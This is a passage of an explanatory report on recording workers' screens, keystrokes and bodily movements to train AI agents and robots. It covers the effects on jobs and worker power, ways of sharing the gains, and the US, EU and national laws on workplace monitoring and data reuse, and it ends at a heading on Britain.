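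Cheaper services can also create jobs in the occupation that AI is changing. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that the effect depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. Suppose agents halve the human work in each customer-support chat. If customers then want three times as many chats, the company needs 50% more staff. Approving invoices is different, because companies don't receive more invoices when approval gets cheaper. The clerks would have to find work elsewhere, even if the savings made everyone else a little better off.

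### If institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who lose their jobs also lose influence. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and governments rely on citizens for taxes, staff and soldiers. This gave even some authoritarian governments a reason to educate people, and that education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

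If AI replaced most workers, a government could live on taxes from AI companies' profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies would have more money for lobbying, and workers would have less. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company or country that kept people in charge would risk losing to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think people might even grow richer for a while as they lose their say. Someone could have an excellent AI doctor, for example, without any influence over what it recommends, so cheaper services don't refute their argument.

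Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Some governments with large oil revenues have neglected their citizens because they don't depend on them for income. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive to neglect people.

Recordings could help concentrate power even before AI replaces most workers. A strike puts pressure on an employer because the work stops, but if a system trained on recordings of the strikers can do 60% of it, the employer can hold out longer. Recording can also expose organising, since a system like Egolab's can alert factory owners when workers gather to talk.

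The larger argument is uncertain at every step. It requires AI to keep improving until it can do most work, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming uninterrupted progress. In an essay translated in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu expects that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5% of work within ten years. Yet *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026) lists him among economists who warn that unemployment could triple in a decade. These views are hard to reconcile, since tripling even a 3% rate would put another 6% of the workforce out of work. His 5% also looks low given how quickly computer-use agents improved in 2025.

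Governments don't always neglect people they don't need. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Many countries look after retired people, partly because they vote. But those governments still depend on other people's work, so they don't show what would happen if governments needed hardly anyone's work. Norway's experience suggests that having strong institutions before the new income arrives matters a great deal.

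Recordings would be only one cause of such a concentration of power. If AI does replace most workers, synthetic data and reinforcement learning would probably make that possible even without recordings, though more slowly for jobs whose methods nobody has written down.

### Sharing the gains

The most popular remedy among the workers Cullen and colleagues surveyed is also one of the weakest. About 70% of those who had learned how AI uses work data wanted the right to sell their own. This resembles "data as labour", the idea that people should earn money for their data as they do for their work. The trouble is that one person's data can often replace another's. Suppose the company in the earlier example has two clerks, and a recording of either one is enough to train the system:

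| Who controls the recordings | What happens if one clerk refuses a deal | What each clerk gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because recording is banned | The company loses 100 | 50 |
| The company | The system still produces 60 | 20 |
| Each clerk separately | The system learns from the other clerk and still produces 60 | 20, including any payment for data |
| Both clerks together | Both stop work, and the company can't use either recording | 50, plus a share of any gains from AI |

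Clerks with different knowledge would earn more from individual sales than this extreme example suggests. Acemoglu wants a market in which experts create and sell high-quality data, which might work well for a surgeon with a rare speciality but would help thousands of people who sew the same seam much less.

Royalties would give contributors a share of later income, but dividing the money is difficult. Influence functions can only roughly estimate how much one recording changed a model, and de-identification may remove the link between a recording and the person who should be paid. Paying every contributor the same amount would avoid the need to trace individual recordings, but the sums could be small. If a robot trained on recordings from JD.com's 600,000 planned participants earned $1 billion a year and 5% went to them, each would get about $83 a year.

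Gans and Landry examine a bonus that the company pays the worker once the system has learned the job. If the bonus is at least as large as the extra pay the worker would have earned without AI, the worker has no reason to obstruct training, and the company can train the system as fast as possible. The bonus compensates the worker for the lost job, but the worker no longer gains from AI. The company could also deny that a particular person's help completed the system, so the contract would need a test that both sides can check.

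A union or cooperative could instead sell a collective licence, which would stop a company from playing its workers off against one another. Cullen and colleagues find that such a licence can leave both workers and the company better off than they would be without AI. But their model has only one company and leaves out disagreements within the union. A developer that can't agree terms with one factory's tailors could record another factory, download an open dataset or generate synthetic data. So the licence would have to cover much of an industry, or knowledge that developers can't get elsewhere. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, the Economic Policy Institute argues for strengthening workers' bargaining position in general, which would still help when the recordings are worth little.

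Under shared ownership, a public fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend without tracing any recordings. The dividend would also reach people who lost their jobs because of recordings of somebody else. According to the podcast Justified Posteriors, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes a cash payment funded by a small tax on the digital sector, along with longer unemployment benefits, retraining and insurance against lower wages. Both approaches fit the problem better than royalties do, because the gains and losses from AI fall on far more people than those who appear in the recordings.

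A dividend wouldn't by itself give people any control, though voting shares or seats on company boards would help. A government that no longer needed its citizens could also cut the dividend, which is a reason to set up the fund while workers can still strike. A ban on recording would protect wages for a time, but it would give up the gains from AI and favour developers who already have large archives. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu argues that democratic institutions should decide the direction of such an important technology, while Gans warns that confining AI to safe uses would leave experimentation "in the hands of the few".

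## Which United States laws apply?

An American employer can usually record what employees do on company computers and train AI on the recordings, because no federal law requires a private employer to ask them first. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applies to government employers, such as cities, but not to private companies. Employees can sue for invasion of privacy, but they generally have to show that they reasonably expected privacy, which is difficult if the staff handbook says the company monitors them. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) that anyone using a work-issued machine should "expect that there's some type of monitoring".

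The limits come from a mix of narrower laws. Most restrict how a company records people, and very few restrict what it can train with the recordings.

### Federal wiretap law

The Wiretap Act bans using a device to intercept the contents of calls, electronic messages and private conversations. Courts have mostly taken "intercept" to mean capturing a message while it is travelling, so the act does not cover a company copying old emails from its own server. A separate law on stored messages lets the provider of an email system read what is on it. Some courts have found that a keystroke logger does not intercept anything, because it records the letters before anybody sends them.

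When a recording counts as interception, an employer has two main defences. The first is consent, which only one party to the conversation has to give. An employee's acceptance of a clear monitoring policy will often be enough. The second covers telephone equipment that a business uses in the ordinary course of its work, which lets call centres listen in to check quality. But in a 1983 case, a federal appeals court held that an employer could listen to a personal call only long enough to find out that it was personal. It is also unclear whether training a general office agent is part of an insurer's ordinary business, so an insurer would be safer getting consent.

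People whose communications an employer illegally intercepts can sue, and a court can award them $10,000 without proof of financial loss. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges.

The act may matter more for head-mounted cameras than for screen recorders. A camera with a microphone can pick up two colleagues talking across the room. If the wearer isn't part of their conversation, the wearer's consent doesn't count. The colleagues would still have to show that they reasonably expected nobody to record them, which is easier in a break room than on a factory floor. Silent video such as Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* avoids this problem.

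### States where everyone has to agree

About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, require every party's consent to record at least some conversations. California requires everyone's consent before a company records a confidential conversation or an outsider reads a message in transit. People can sue for $5,000 per violation, and prosecutors can bring charges.

Moving the recorder to another state doesn't necessarily avoid the first state's law. In 2006, California's supreme court applied California law to calls with Californian clients that a brokerage had recorded at its office in Georgia.

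These laws also affect people who film at home. If a contributor in Los Angeles leaves the microphone on while washing dishes, it may pick up a private conversation with a sister who never agreed to be recorded. Turning off the sound is much simpler than getting consent from every visitor.

### Notice in New York, Connecticut and Delaware

Three states have laws that specifically require employers to tell employees about electronic monitoring:

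| State | What the employer must do | Penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Give new employees written notice, have them acknowledge it, and post it at work | $500, rising to $3,000 for a third violation | Attorney general |
| Connecticut | Give written notice of the types of monitoring, and post it | $500, rising to $3,000 for a third violation | Labour commissioner |
| Delaware | Give notice each day employees use company email or internet, or once if they acknowledge it | $100 per violation | Courts, through a civil claim |

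New York's and Delaware's laws cover monitoring of phone calls, email and internet use. Connecticut's also covers cameras and most other ways of collecting information about employees without watching them directly, but only on the employer's premises.

None of these laws lets employees refuse monitoring or requires employers to mention AI training. For example, if employees at a New York company signed a general monitoring notice in 2022, when the company wanted to catch data leaks, it could probably start training an agent in 2026 without sending another notice.

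### Hands and faces in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act applies when a private company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face or hand geometry. The company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue without showing harm and recover $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. Since 2024, each person can generally recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind by the same company.

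Measurements that software takes from an ordinary photograph can be a scan, even though the photograph itself isn't. This makes hand tracking a difficult case. *EgoScale* uses software that estimates the positions of 21 points on each hand, and the distances between such points could reveal the length of each finger. A developer could argue that it wants to know how the hand moves, not whose hand it is. In 2024, a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about faces and held that measurements that can't identify anyone fall outside the act. The argument would be weaker if the hand measurements were precise enough to tell workers apart.

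The act also bans companies from selling or otherwise profiting from these scans, even with a signed release. A data firm in Illinois may therefore take a greater risk if it sells hand measurements than if it sells raw video and leaves the buyer to measure the hands.

### California's privacy act

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees, job applicants and contractors since 2023. It applies to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $26 million, and to some smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data. These businesses must tell people what information they collect and why. People can ask to see, correct or delete their information, with exceptions, and can stop a business from selling it.

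The definition of personal information is very broad. It includes employment records, video, browsing history, conclusions about someone's abilities and even AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2027* (2026), an analysis of a bill on worker data. If an office agent can repeat a colleague's home address, a request to delete that address might therefore apply to the trained model as well as the recording. But the definition excludes de-identified data, so a company that removes identifying details well enough avoids most of these duties.

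The act also requires a business to get consent before using personal information in a way that is incompatible with what people reasonably expected when the business collected it. Employees who wrote emails to arrange deliveries could argue that they didn't expect an agent to learn from those emails. This may be the best argument under current American law against retraining on old records, but it is largely untested.

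Regulations that took effect in January 2026 require risk assessments, in which a business weighs the benefits of using data against the risks to privacy. A business needs one before it sells personal information or, with some exceptions for payroll and similar tasks, uses sensitive information such as health details. It also needs one if it uses software to judge employees' performance by systematically observing them. Training AI can trigger the requirement too, but only for certain systems, such as those that make hiring decisions, identify people or read emotions. An agent that renames files does none of these things, but a company that records whole screens to train one would probably still need an assessment, because the recordings are likely to capture health details.

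The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the act. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches, so an employee who objects to how the company uses a recording has to persuade a public official to act.

### Organising and bargaining

Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. It doesn't cover independent contractors, so it probably excludes many people who film chores for data firms. The Congressional Research Service notes that supervisors have no bargaining rights either. An employer breaks the law if its conduct "reasonably tends" to restrain or coerce employees, whether or not it has that effect.

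The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces these rules. Employees file a charge, and the board's general counsel decides whether to prosecute. NLRB's *Interfering with employee rights* says employers may not spy on union activity or give the impression of spying, and it defines spying as "doing something out of the ordinary to observe the activity". A company that records everyone's clicks to train an agent could argue that it does nothing out of the ordinary when the recorder happens to capture a message about a union. Its case would be much weaker if it searched the recordings for organisers, or installed the recorder in response to a protest like the flyers against tracking that Meta's employees put up in May 2026 (The Next Web, *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*, 2026).

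Jennifer Abruzzo, then the board's general counsel, warned in *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (2022) that "omnipresent surveillance" could interfere with employees' rights. She urged the board to presume that sufficiently intrusive monitoring is illegal. Her successor's office withdrew the memo on 14 February 2025 (NLRB, *General Counsel Memos*).

The current general counsel, Crystal Carey, took office in January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026). The appointment of James Macy in August gave the board a 3–1 Republican majority. In a memo that month, Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, listed decisions that she wants the board to overturn. At least three matter for recording:

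| Decision | Present rule | What Carey wants |
|---|---|---|
| *Stericycle* (2023) | A work rule is presumed illegal if employees could reasonably read it as discouraging organising | To overturn it |
| *Endurance* (2024) | A union gives up its right to bargain over a change only if it does so clearly | A return to a 2019 test that asks whether the contract's wording covers the change |
| *Wendt* (2023) | Employers have limited freedom to make changes without bargaining because they made similar ones before | To challenge it |

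The second decision could make the most difference to a unionised office. The board has treated hidden workplace cameras as a subject for bargaining since 1997, and a screen recorder is similar enough that an employer should normally bargain before installing one. A contract that lets management "introduce new technology" probably isn't specific enough under *Endurance* to let the company install the recorder without bargaining, though it might be under the 2019 test. The union has no veto in either case, because an employer can generally go ahead once talks reach a genuine deadlock.

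Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, points out that existing decisions remain binding until the board changes them. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the new majority overturned its first precedent in September 2026, but that case was about how employers may discipline workers for outbursts. The rules on spying and bargaining are much the same for now, but employers have good reason to expect them to loosen.

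### A refund request in Fresno

Suppose Priya, who works in Fresno, answers customer chats for a hotel chain. The chain records her screen and keystrokes to train a customer-support agent, and she has accepted its monitoring policy. Tom, a customer in San Diego, asks for a refund because his daughter is in the hospital.

The federal wiretap law probably doesn't stop the chain from recording the chat, because Priya has consented. California's recording law also requires Tom's consent if the chat is confidential. Courts have often found that people expect written messages to leave a record, so the California law may not apply to the chat. If Priya phones Tom, the chain should tell him before it records the call.

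The chain faces a greater risk if an outside AI developer's software receives the chat as Tom types. A company can't eavesdrop on its own conversation, but the developer may count as an outsider. In 2025, a federal judge in California let customers pursue a claim against Google over call-centre software because Google was allegedly able to use their calls to improve its own AI. At $5,000 a violation, 2,000 chats could cost $10 million. The chain could reduce the risk by telling Tom, before the chat starts, who will receive his words and that they will be used to train AI.

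California's privacy act gives Priya and Tom the right to know about the recording and to ask the chain to delete their information. The daughter's illness is health information, so the chain should also carry out a risk assessment. Illinois's law doesn't apply, since nobody is scanning a face or hand in Illinois. Labour law would matter if a manager searched Priya's recordings for messages about a union.

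Tom can close the chat if he dislikes the terms, but Priya risks her job if she refuses. None of these laws clearly stops the companies in the chain from training an agent to do her work once they have given the right notices.

### What the states did in 2026

*Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025) notes that American policymakers had rarely made AI's effects on workers a central concern, but that this had begun to change, especially in 2025. In 2026, states passed several laws on monitoring and automated decisions, but California's main bill on training failed.

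| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1883 | AI tools that read employees' emotions or collect neural data | Signed 30 September |
| California SB 947 | Firing or disciplining people on the basis of automated decisions | Signed 30 September |
| California AB 1331 | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Signed |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Notice when automated tools play a large part in employment decisions | Signed 27 May, with notices required from October 2027 |
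| California AB 2027 | Training AI on workers' personal information to replace them | Stopped in committee 14 May |
| Washington's Worker Data Privacy Act | Selling workplace records | Proposed |

ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that California will also require employers to notify workers in writing when AI causes mass layoffs. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping* (2026) confirms that the limits on bathroom monitoring became law. Connecticut's notices must identify the tool and explain what data it uses, according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*.

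SB 947 limits how an employer can use a recording after making it. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that an employer can't fire or discipline someone solely because of an automated system's output. If the employer relies mainly on the system, a person has to confirm the result, and the employee can ask what data was used. The law also bans employers from using such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them for it. An employer could still use the recordings to train an agent to replace workers.

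Earlier drafts of AB 1883, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would have regulated how employers use worker data, banned surveillance tools from inferring who was organising, and let employees sue. The final law bans only AI surveillance tools that read emotions or collect neural data, with exceptions for safety and some federal defence and aviation work. The labour commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. Ordinary screen recorders and head-mounted cameras remain legal. But the definition of neural data includes measurements of nerves outside the brain, so the law might cover wristbands that track fingers by reading signals to the hand muscles.

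### The bill that would have restricted training

AB 2027 dealt directly with workplace capture. It would have banned employers from using a worker's personal information to train AI to "replicate, automate, or replace a worker's job", and from giving the information to anyone else for that purpose. It would also have barred software suppliers from using data about their customers' workers to build such a system and sell it to others. The labour commissioner, prosecutors, workers and their unions could have enforced the ban through court orders to stop violations and penalties of up to $500 per violation.

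A March draft of the bill went further and would have limited employers to collecting data "strictly necessary to administer the employment relationship", according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2027* (2026). An April amendment narrowed it to personal information. The bill passed two committees, the second by 10 votes to 3, but the Appropriations Committee held it back on 14 May, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026). The legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

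The California Federation of Labor Unions argued that people "may be unknowingly training their robot replacements" as they do their jobs. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill ignored AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection partly agreed. It suggested that the bill's author reconsider the bans on automating and replicating work, since automating a dull task can free workers for more rewarding ones. But a ban only on replacement would be hard to enforce, because a company could say it was training an assistant, then lay people off a year later.

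Another weakness of the bill was that it used the privacy act's definition of personal information, so an employer could have de-identified its recordings and trained on them anyway. Wilkins reports that Washington's proposal covers de-identified records too, which would close that gap for sales. The Californian bill may also have been too broad, because it covered independent contractors and the committee's summary lists no exception for people who agree. It might have stopped an accountant from taking paid work demonstrating invoice processing.

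### The gap between monitoring and training

Most current laws regulate the recording itself. Whether it is legal can depend on whether somebody knew about it, whether the camera was in a bathroom, or whether the software scanned a face. An employer can comply by giving notice, getting a signature or moving the camera. These steps don't address the objection of a clerk who accepts monitoring for security but doesn't want the recordings used to train a replacement.

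Wage law doesn't clearly help either. In *Training Your Replacement One Keystroke at a Time*, De Stefano, a labour law professor at York University in Toronto, calls the capture of ordinary work for AI training "hidden wage theft". The phrase reasonably describes the economic complaint, since the employer gets a second product from the same hour of work. But federal wage law mainly requires employers to pay at least the minimum wage and overtime, and the employer has already paid the clerk for that hour.

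The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, and it can require a company to delete trained models as a remedy. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models built with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos. A data firm could face a similar case if it told contributors it was filming them for quality control, then sold the videos to robot developers. A company that openly told people it was training robots would be much safer, because the FTC's power depends on deception or unfairness.

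The main frontier AI bills in Congress focus on testing powerful models and blocking dangerous ones, and don't appear to regulate the collection of workplace recordings. A narrower bill, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, would let people sue companies that use their personal data to train AI without their express prior consent. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in July 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. If it passed, courts might still have to decide whether an employee who clicked "accept" to keep a job had really consented.

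## Which laws apply in Europe, India and China?

In the European Union, a company has to justify how it uses a recording as well as how it made it. This makes training an agent on recordings of employees' screens difficult but not impossible. India's privacy act has a broad exception for employers, and its main duties don't start until May 2027. Chinese law generally requires separate consent before a company passes personal data to another company, though the Chinese government promotes the collection of robot data.

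### Recording clerks in Lyon

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including information collected at work. If a delivery company in Lyon recorded its clerks' screens and keystrokes while they approved invoices, in order to train an office agent, the recordings would contain personal data about the clerks and everyone whose name appeared on a screen.

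The company needs a legal basis, meaning one of six permitted reasons for using personal data. The employment contract doesn't provide one, because clerks can approve invoices without being recorded. Consent counts only if people give it freely and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considers employees unlikely to be free to refuse their employer. Its 2020 guidelines on consent describe an exception in which a crew films part of an office and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere. Consent to screen recording might also be valid if the company needed only 50 volunteers out of 500 clerks, and if managers never found out who had refused.

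Most employers would instead rely on legitimate interests. The company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the clerks' rights don't outweigh that aim. Building an agent is a lawful aim, but necessity is harder to show, since OpenCUA's recordings came cheaply from willing contributors. The company could answer that staged tasks leave out the interruptions of a real working day. A regulator might accept that argument for recording a few applications over a few weeks, but probably not for recording every keystroke indefinitely. Any clerk could object, and the company would then have to stop using that clerk's data unless it had compelling reasons to continue.

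A company may use data about health, religion, union membership and several other "special categories" only with explicit consent or under another narrow exception. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that this rule covers a whole dataset if a company collects sensitive and ordinary items together and can't separate them. One message about a hospital appointment could therefore bring a whole batch of screenshots under the rule. The patient may be a customer, and the clerk whose screen is recorded can't consent on a customer's behalf. Filtering out such messages before storage would help, but the filter would have to catch nearly all of them.

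Hand measurements from a head-mounted camera usually fall outside the GDPR's special categories of data. Biometric data belongs to those categories only when a company uses it to identify someone, which a robot developer has no need to do.

Before recording starts, the company must tell the clerks what it will collect, why, for how long and who will receive it. It must also write an impact assessment, which sets out the risks to the clerks and how the company will reduce them. Clerks can then ask for a copy of their data, which the company must normally provide within a month, and can often have their data erased. For serious breaches, the company can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

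### Emails from Dublin

Meta didn't install its recorder in Europe, but the recorder captured messages that European staff sent to American colleagues. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Vienna privacy group noyb, told Paul and Sterling that even this limited capture could break the GDPR. She argued that employees wrote the messages to do their jobs, and that feeding them into an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called it "essential" that Ireland's regulator investigate.

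Sardeli's point about purpose is strong. The GDPR generally requires a company that wants to reuse data to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what people would expect, and how the reuse could affect them. All three factors weigh against training a system that may replace the writers. It is less certain how much of the GDPR covers a recording made in California. That may depend on whether Meta's European offices take part in the processing or whether the capture counts as monitoring people in Europe.

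The GDPR relaxes a company's duties to find and delete a person's data when it truly can't tell whose data is whose. Meta therefore didn't necessarily breach the GDPR if, as it said, it couldn't find or delete individual records. But an employee can offer extra details to help identify their data, such as the date and wording of an email.

A sale like Spirit's would raise the same question of purpose in Europe. Replacing names with codes wouldn't resolve that question, because the data would still be personal for a seller who kept the key linking codes to names. In 2025 the Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal for a buyer with no realistic way to identify anyone. But it held that the company that collected the data must still inform people about who will receive it.

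Carolan (2026), in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, writes that EU privacy law doesn't permit the kind of recording Meta did of its American staff. According to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, De Stefano, a labour law professor in Toronto, said only that it may be illegal. He is probably closer to the truth, because a small voluntary programme with good filters could be legal.

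### A fine for screenshots in France

France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, has applied much of this test to screen monitoring. On 19 December 2024 it fined a real estate company €40,000 over cameras in its offices and monitoring software on remote workers' computers. The software was Time Doctor, according to Botchorichvili's *France*.

Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) describes how a real estate company monitored workers with software called Time Doctor. The software recorded workers as idle after 3 to 15 minutes without a key press or mouse movement, and the company could deduct that time from their pay if they didn't explain it or make it up. Time Doctor also timed the use of each website and program, and took screenshots at intervals that managers chose for each person.

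Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) describes the breaches. The CNIL found that the tracking intruded on employees too much for the company to rely on legitimate interests, so the tracking had no legal basis. The company hadn't given staff enough information or carried out an impact assessment. Several people shared one administrator login, so nobody could trace who had looked at the data. The office cameras recorded sound and pictures continuously, even during breaks, although the company only wanted to prevent theft.

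The fine was small because the company was small. In the earlier case that Arthur Cox mentions, the CNIL fined Amazon €32 million over a system that monitored employees' activity and performance.

A company that recorded screens only to train an agent, and never docked anyone's pay, would have a better case on proportionality but not on the other points. For example, if Meta had exposed European employees' recordings to its whole workforce, its security would have been harder to defend than that of a firm with one shared password.

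### When the agent itself contains personal data

Two days before the French decision, the EDPB adopted an opinion on AI models at the Irish regulator's request. It rejected, as a general rule, the argument by some developers that a trained model falls outside the GDPR because it contains only numbers. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract that data or that the model would output it in response to a query. The developer has to show this with evidence, such as tests that try to extract the training data.

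Under the opinion, legitimate interests can justify training in some cases. Regulators apply the same three-part test and look closely at what people reasonably expected. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to erase the data and, where proportionate, the model. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach doesn't by itself make later use unlawful, though the regulator can still punish the breach.

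Extraction tests would therefore be worth running for the company in Lyon. An agent that has learned only where the "Approve" button is might pass, but one that can reproduce a supplier's private phone number would still be subject to the GDPR, and the supplier could ask the company to erase the number.

### The complaints against Outlier

People paid to train AI are now testing some of these rules. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, a data company in which Meta has a large stake, over its platform Outlier. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), more than 900,000 freelancers use Outlier for tasks such as writing prompts and ranking chatbots' answers.

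Scale AI faces five GDPR complaints over the tracking of Outlier AI trainers, each on behalf of one worker. Two went to Austria's regulator and one each to the regulators of France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale has no main establishment in the EU.

The complaints concern trackers on workers' devices, repeated identity checks, and Scale's alleged failure to answer requests for personal data. Reuters reported that researchers had found as many as 19 trackers, some associated with TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that the tool Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input and contacted its servers every few seconds, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier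 Platform* (2026). Researchers said such records could be used to recreate a work session, which makes them similar to the raw logs that developers use to train computer-use agents.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It says that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that the tools prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and ensure correct pay. It also says it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

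Outlier also has its own screen monitor, separate from the trackers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August notice under which some projects capture the screen about once a minute, including other tabs and notifications. Scale normally deletes the images after seven days and any video after 90 days. Contributors who refuse can't do paid work on those projects. Scale emphasised consent in public, but in this notice it relies on legitimate interests. That is probably the better choice, because contributors have little freedom to refuse.

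Fraud prevention is a reasonable argument for some screen monitoring, since a contributor could have a chatbot write the answers, but a poor one for letting LinkedIn or TikTok know which page a contributor has open. No regulator has ruled on the complaints, and noyb's announcement gives no date for a decision.

Freelancers on such platforms should soon have further protection. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the Platform Work Directive, which also covers self-employed people. It bans platforms from using automated systems to process private conversations, or to collect data while someone isn't working or offering to work. The directive could also cover apps that pay people to film chores, if the apps use software to manage or monitor contributors.

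### Proposed limits on access requests

Workers can use GDPR access requests to find out what a company has recorded. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of changes that the European Parliament is still discussing, would give companies more grounds to refuse these requests. An employer could object, for example, that a worker wanted the data as evidence for an employment dispute.

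*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposed rules to four past cases. In one, Uber drivers used access requests to learn how software set their fares and matched them with passengers, and an Amsterdam appeal court largely supported them in 2023. The study concludes that the drivers would have found it harder to learn this under the proposed rules. Thomas Le Bonniec, who co-wrote the study, also works at DiPLab, a research group that supported noyb's complaints, so the study isn't from a neutral party. But its main point is sound, because employees can rarely prove misuse of recordings that only their employer can see.

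The Commission expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though it did not do a full impact assessment. As first proposed in November 2025, the package would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, and relax the rules on sensitive data accidentally left in a training set. The second change could help the company in Lyon considerably, since stray medical messages are its hardest problem.

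### Works councils

Employees find it hard to use their individual rights against an employer, but in several EU countries elected staff representatives can act for all employees. These representatives usually sit on a works council, which covers one company or site and represents union members and non-members alike.

German works councils have the most power. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, so an employer can't avoid it by promising to use a screen recorder only for AI training. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council can go to court to stop an employer who starts without agreement, and can bring in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. But many German workplaces, especially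 small ones, have never elected a council.

Dutch councils have a similar right to withhold consent, though a court can overrule them. In France, the employer must consult the council but can go ahead even if the council disagrees. But in February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's trial of new AI tools because the consultation hadn't finished.

National law can also restrict the recording itself. Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970 allows equipment that could monitor staff if the employer needs it for production, safety or security and has an agreement with unions or a permit from the labour inspectorate. heise online's report that Italy explicitly forbids logging employees' actions is therefore a little too absolute. The site also reports that Germany allows keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. But Germany's best-known ruling, from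 2017, concerned an employer that had secretly logged a programmer's keystrokes to catch misconduct, and open recording under an agreement with the works council would be a different case.

A works council can negotiate what the GDPR leaves vague, such as which applications to record, who may see the recordings and whether the company may sell the agent trained on them. It can't waive employees' GDPR rights, and it doesn't represent the customers and suppliers whose messages appear on employees' screens.

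### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates what AI systems do, so it affects the recording of work much less than the GDPR does. It imposes strict duties on high-risk systems. According to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*, these include systems used for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring. An agent that approves invoices does none of these things, but a tool like Egolab's, which ranked workers and measured their idle time, would probably be high-risk if a European factory used it.

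Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delayed duties include informing employees before using a high-risk system at work. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

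Two other parts of the act already apply. Employers can't use AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The summary should reveal whether they used workplace recordings, but it doesn't have to name the workplaces.

Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, told Carolan that privacy is a "woefully insufficient" basis for regulating digital technology at work. She argues that Meta wanted to pool its employees' labour and had little interest in any one person's behaviour. A company could comply with the GDPR and still build an agent that replaces the people it recorded. In December 2025 the Parliament voted 451 to 45 for proposals that would restrict automated decisions on hiring and firing and give workers more say over such systems. The proposals aren't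 binding and would do little to give people a share in an agent's value.

### Britain

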